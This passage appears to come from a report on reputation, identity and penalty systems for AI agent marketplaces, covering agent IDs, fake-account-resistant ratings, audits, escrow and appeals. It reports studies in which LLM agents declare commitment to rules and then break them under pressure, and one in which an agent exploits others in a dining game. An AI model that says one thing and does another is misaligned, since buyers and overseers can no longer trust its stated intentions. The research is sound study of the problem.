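3. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

Signing up again with the same credential produces the same pseudonym, so the marketplace can refuse the second account. A banned person also stays banned, although the marketplace never learns who they are. The issuer can't trace what the person does, even if it shares its data with the marketplace.

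*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proofs of personhood don't carry over to agents, because copying an agent costs almost nothing and no current standard ensures that agents are distinct. This is a serious problem if each agent gets its own vote. But a marketplace only needs to count principals, because it can let one principal run a thousand agents as long as they share one vote on each seller and a ban on one applies to all.

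People can still get around this limit. If a marketplace accepts five issuers, a person may be able to open five accounts, one with each issuer's credential. People can also lend or sell their credentials. Companies need a separate rule, such as one account per registration number, but founding another company may cost little compared with the earnings from cheating.

### A record of what changed

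A lasting account doesn't help buyers much if the agent behind it changes without notice. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an ID that links to information such as past incidents. One part of the ID identifies the instance, and another identifies the system and changes whenever the underlying model does. A fine-tuned (further trained) model gets a new ID that links to the old one. When an agent creates helpers, their IDs link back to it, so it can't avoid blame by delegating fraud.

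Changing the model behind an agent can change how often it breaks rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules. Each agent first said how it would handle pressure to break a policy, then faced that pressure in a workplace scenario. The agents expressed a strong commitment to the rules in all 5,760 runs, but GLM-5.3-Flash then broke them 6.2% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 5.5% and Gemma4-31B 2.9%. An operator that replaced Gemma with GLM would about double the rate of violations in these scenarios, and asking the agent about its intentions wouldn't reveal the change. The differences are only a few percentage points, though, and replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no clear difference.

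Instructions and memory can also change how an agent behaves. Removing the persona and memories made Gemma comply about 6 percentage points less often but had no clear effect on the other two models. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that restoring an agent's original self-description didn't restore its original behaviour once it had built up memories under a different description. A change log should therefore also record memory resets and transfers.

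An operator can log a change to an agent's instructions without publishing them by posting a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. But it could post the hash of one set of instructions and run another. If a separate company hosts the agent, that company could confirm which version is running, but an operator that runs its own agent has no outside host to do this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a fingerprint of the model with continuing checks of the agent's behaviour, so that a secret replacement shows up as a change in performance. The paper proves security theorems for the design, but in practice a cheat might choose a replacement that performs normally until a valuable deal comes along.

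Once a platform knows about a change, it can give less weight to older ratings. Under the Beta rule, a seller with 200 good ratings still scored 94.8% after ten bad ones in a row. If the platform counts ratings from before the change at a tenth of their weight, the seller starts at 95.5% and the same ten bad ratings lower its score to 65.6%. The right discount depends on how much the change affects behaviour, so a seller shouldn't lose its record for correcting a typing error.

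### Ratings that fake accounts can't inflate for free

Identity checks will miss some fake accounts, and many markets won't have any. Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin to work without identity checks. It uses only existing blockchain payment records, and a provider's score can differ from buyer to buyer.

Anduin builds a graph that links each buyer to the providers it has paid. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, it looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the first buyer already uses. Each link is like a pipe whose capacity is the total paid, and the rating is the most that can flow from the first buyer to the unfamiliar provider.

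For example, buyer A has paid provider P $4. Buyer B has paid $8 to P and $8 to another provider, Q, which A has never used. Buyer C has paid $1 to each provider. The route from A through P and B to Q can carry $4, because A's payment is the smallest on that route. The route through P and C can carry $1. Both routes start with A's $4 payment, so together they can carry no more than $4, and Q's rating is 4.

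A cheat now opens provider X and creates 1,000 fake buyers.

| What the cheat does | Money paid to P | X's rating for buyer A |
|---|---|---|
| Each fake buyer pays X $100 | $0 | 0 |
| One fake buyer also pays P $2 | $2 | 2 |
| All 1,000 fake buyers split that $2 payment to P | $2 | 2 |
| One fake buyer pays P $4 | $4 | 4 |

The $100 payments only move money between the cheat's own wallets, so they cost only the fees, which total $17 at 1.7 cents each. They don't raise X's rating, because no route leads from A to X until a fake buyer pays P. Ramji and colleagues prove that X's rating can't exceed what the cheat has paid to providers that A already uses, however many accounts the cheat creates.

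A practical weakness of the basic version is that no rating can exceed what the buyer itself has spent, so for 78% of buyers, several providers tied. An amplified version counts A's payment to P once for every buyer that has paid both P and the candidate. In the example, A's $4 counts twice, once each for B and C, so Q's rating rises to 8. The cheat's spending still limits X's rating.

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments made between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. They tested the ratings on the 813 buyers who, in the 30 days after a June cutoff, paid an established provider they had never paid before. They checked how often each rating rule had ranked that provider first, then calculated how much a simulated attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first.

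| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, basic | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicted purchases about as well as the best simple rule and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. But attacking only the biggest buyer cost $291, about two days of that buyer's average spending.

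The attack may cost even less than this if the cheat needs the service it buys from P anyway. The proof also assumes that the cheat controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. A patient cheat could get around this by first selling A a genuine service for $4. Its fake buyers could then create routes by paying that provider instead of P, so the money would go to the cheat itself. The basic version would still cap X's rating at A's total spending, but in the amplified version each additional fake buyer could raise the rating.

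A more basic problem is that payments show which providers buyers chose, but not whether they were satisfied. A buyer that paid once and got nothing looks the same as one that paid once and was happy, and 51% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. So although Anduin makes popularity hard to fake, it needs reports of bad service to punish cheats.

EigenTrust is an older method that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each member divides one unit of trust among the members that have served it well. The algorithm repeatedly passes trust along these links, and at each step it returns a fixed share to a few members that everyone trusts from the start. Suppose that share is 20%, and honest members pass 1% of all trust to a group of fakes that trust only each other. The group's total trust T then settles at 4%, the solution to T = 0.8 × (1%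 + T). Adding more fakes only divides that 4% among more members. If honest members pass the group no trust, its total is zero.

EigenTrust therefore also makes fake accounts useless without an outside link, but it sets no price for that link. A member that has dealt with only one seller gives that seller all its trust, even if the purchase cost a cent. However, EigenTrust can use reports of satisfaction, which Anduin doesn't have.

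### A limit on losses

*AgentValve* limits how much honest buyers can lose to a cheat, rather than ranking sellers. Each agent extends trust, measured in money, to others it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links from buyer to seller has enough unused capacity, and the payment ties up that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees the capacity and adds the value of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller, while bad feedback removes the capacity permanently.

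If honest agents have extended $10 to each of two accounts that a cheat controls, they can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. In simulations, this limit stayed the same with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Under a rule that added up everyone's positive feedback, however, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

The limit applies to a single moment, though, and a cheat can raise it. If the cheat completes a $10 job honestly and gets good feedback, honest agents have up to $30 at risk. If buyers don't notice fraud before the feedback deadline, the capacity also returns and the cheat can use it again. A malicious buyer can also use bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents, although *AgentValve* limits the damage to a multiple of what the attacker has paid them.

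*AgentValve* is also expensive for small purchases. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent. On a sparse network built from real Ethereum transactions, it approved only half of the sampled payments, even with the loosest route limits tested. It approved nearly all payments on denser artificial networks. It might suit payments of tens or hundreds of dollars in a market where most agents already have several trading partners.

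### Truthful reports

The simplest safeguard is to accept ratings only for completed transactions. When a payment goes through, the marketplace's software gives the buyer permission to post one rating. The seller shouldn't control this permission, although it did in early drafts of ERC-8004. The comparison of hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia suggests that such a rule deters fake reviews. It doesn't stop sellers from buying from themselves, so the platform also has to discard ratings between accounts with the same principal. Even with both rules, real customers can still lie, stay silent or make mistakes.

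If both sides rate each other, the platform can prevent retaliation by revealing the ratings simultaneously. A blockchain needs an extra step, because anyone can read what others post. Each side first posts a hash of its rating combined with a random number. Once both hashes are posted, each side publishes its rating and number, which anyone can check against the hash. Without the random number, the other side could hash all five possible star ratings and see which one matched. A side that sees a bad rating may still refuse to reveal its own, so each should put down a small deposit that it loses if it doesn't reveal.

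Revealing both sides' ratings at the same time reduced reciprocal ratings among people on RentACoder, but nobody appears to have tested this with LLM agents. An agent may not fear revenge, but its principal can lose money from a bad rating and could tell the agent to avoid conflict. Letting only buyers rate is simpler and also worked well in Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels's laboratory market.

Software can detect some failures without a report from a human or an LLM. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before they commit to a deal, using shared definitions of words such as "delivery". Software can then compare the result with those terms. For a $5 translation, it can check whether the whole document arrived on time and in the right language, although it can't fully check the meaning. Each side can also sign a log of its own actions. The signature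 stops the signer from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the log is true.

Recording both the promise and the result also makes it possible to score lying and defection separately. In the diner's dilemma of *When Agents Lie*, such a record would have shown that Claude usually did what it announced, which was to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. However, automatic checks reward whatever they measure, so a translator with a perfect score for punctuality may still produce unusable translations.

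Random audits can check what the software can't. In the market of Lei and colleagues, a false claim earns the seller $2 more than an honest sale. If a platform audits 2% of sales and its auditors never miss a false claim, the fine has to exceed $100, more than twelve times the price of the product, to make lying unprofitable. Auditing 20% of sales would lower that threshold to $10, but the audits would cost ten times as much.

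The auditor's incentives matter too. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites. It often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. A marketplace could reduce this risk by choosing auditors at random, paying them itself and occasionally checking their work. In ERC-8004, sellers choose their own checkers, which creates the same risk.

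Sellers also need a way to appeal, since false complaints and stolen identities can damage an honest seller's reputation. The platform could show the seller the complaint and the evidence, mark the rating as disputed, and have someone who wasn't involved in the first decision review the case by a deadline. A small fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage sellers from contesting every complaint.

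The earlier model of noisy records gives a rough idea of how appeals affect cooperation. With a continuation probability of 0.8 and a 10% chance of a false accusation each round, the record has to catch 45% of defections to sustain cooperation. If appeals cut false accusations to 5%, it needs to catch only 35%. But if appeals also clear a quarter of the guilty, a record that used to catch 45% catches only about 34%, and cooperation fails. Appeals therefore need to be decided on good evidence, because being lenient with everyone would be worse than having no appeals.

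### Penalties that reach the principal

A bad rating threatens only future business. Suppose a principal expects another $500 of profit from a marketplace and could gain $2,000 by cheating on one large job. If the chance of being caught is 50%, its expected loss of future profit is only $250. To deter it, the marketplace would need to require a deposit of $3,500, because 0.5 × ($500 + $3,500) = $2,000. If better checks raise the chance of being caught to 90%, a deposit of about $1,720 is enough. Checks and deposits are therefore partial substitutes, and the cheaper combination depends on the service.

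Escrow is most useful for large deals, for newcomers and for sellers that may be about to leave. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, a delay before a transaction becomes final, so that principals can cancel deals they didn't authorise. The delay would also let buyers inspect what they bought before the seller gets the money. For a one-cent request, though, both measures cost more than they protect, so it is probably better to accept a few losses and stop using the seller responsible.

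Liability has to cover harm that exceeds the seller's deposit or is discovered after the seller gets the deposit back. A software agent might deliver code with a flaw that a thief exploits a year later. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that agents aren't legal entities, so the claim has to be against a person or company. Identity binding provides evidence of whom the agent was acting for. The software enforced liability perfectly in Erlei and Meub's market, but a real buyer would have to prove its case and might find that the principal has no money or lives in another country.

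Exclusion makes sense when a principal keeps committing fraud despite smaller penalties. It should apply to the principal's account, because a principal with a hundred agent names can keep operating after losing one. But banning all of a company's agents because one malfunctioned would be harsh. A platform could suspend that agent first and extend the ban to the account if the principal's other agents do the same thing.

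The platform should send the notice of a penalty and the bill for any fine to the principal as well as the agent. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, merchants hardly reacted to a rating penalty unless a note told them to reverse their last change, and a principal can filter out such notes. A fine on the principal's account is harder to ignore, especially if the notice names the agent and the deal responsible.

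Contracts like those in *CoopEval* avoid some of these problems by changing what agents earn in the current deal, if an authority can enforce them.

### Objections to keeping such records

The strongest objection to this infrastructure is probably that it enables surveillance. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that others could track an agent by its ID, as cookies track people on the web, and that a personal assistant running for months could reveal a lot about its user. Anduin depends on payments that anyone can read, so competitors may be able to see which suppliers a company's agents use.

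Adler and colleagues' pseudonyms prevent marketplaces from linking a user's accounts, although each marketplace can still follow what the user does there. But if nobody can link a principal's accounts, a cheat banned from one marketplace starts with a clean record in the next. Chan and colleagues recommend IDs mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in large financial transactions. Using separate pseudonyms for small purchases and an identity held by an intermediary for large ones therefore seems a sensible compromise.

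Newcomers and small operators would bear much of the burden. Anduin doesn't rate a new provider until a suitable buyer pays that provider, and it can't rate anything for a buyer that has made no payments. *AgentValve* lets a new provider buy its first trust for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it gets. People who run their own agents may have no simple way to get an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated ID service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites. Small jobs backed by escrow could also help newcomers, since a deposit helped new sellers get their first human customers sooner.

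The owner of the records can also gain power over everyone in them. A seller with 3,000 good ratings will hesitate to leave a marketplace that won't let it export them, even if the fees double. Signed, exportable ratings would help, but a seller could leave out the bad ones. The export therefore needs a signed total so that the next marketplace can tell whether any ratings are missing. Exportable ratings don't prevent what Reid and colleagues call reputation capture, where well-known agents attract more deals, collect more ratings and pull further ahead whatever their quality.

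Records that expose cheats can also help sellers keep prices high. In Green and Porter's model, firms have trouble sustaining a cartel because they can't see who broke the agreement. A public ledger of every sale and price could show them. Pricing software can also keep prices high without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations which found that, in markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

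A marketplace can reduce this danger by publishing whether sellers kept their promises and keeping individual prices private. Keeping prices private conflicts with Anduin's use of payment amounts. A version that counts payments and ignores their size predicted purchases about equally well, but it would be much easier to manipulate because a tiny fake payment would count as much as a large one.

### Which requirements have evidence behind them

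"Untested" in this table means that no experiment covered here compared agents or people with and without the measure, though some of these designs have proofs or simulations.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names that sellers can't abandon | Tested only with people | Erasable ratings removed much of the benefit of reputation in Wibral's experiment |
| A verified principal behind each agent | Untested | Proposals only |
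| One private account per principal | Untested | Cryptographic designs exist |
| A log of changes to model, instructions and memory | Untested | Kang and colleagues show that changing the model can alter LLM agents' conduct, but not that a log helps buyers |
| Ratings that resist fake accounts | Untested | Anduin has proofs and simulated attacks on real payment data |
| A limit on losses to fake accounts | Untested | *AgentValve* has proofs and simulations |
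| Ratings only from real customers | Tested only with people | Hotel reviews showed fewer signs of faking where only customers could post |
| Simultaneous reveal of ratings | Tested only with people | Reciprocal ratings fell on RentACoder, but the laboratory gain could be chance |
| An accurate record of conduct | Tested with LLM agents | Records of strangers' moves raised cooperation from 10% to 41% in the prisoner's dilemma of *CoopEval* |
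| Random audits | Untested | Only the arithmetic of deterrence |
| A right of appeal | Untested | Theory shows why false accusations do harm |
| Escrow | Tested with LLM agents | Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run in the market of Lei and colleagues, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Liability for failed work | Tested with LLM agents | Every customer took part in Erlei and Meub's market, where software enforced the rule |
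| Penalties and bans that reach the principal | Untested | No experiment let principals respond to a penalty by changing their agents |
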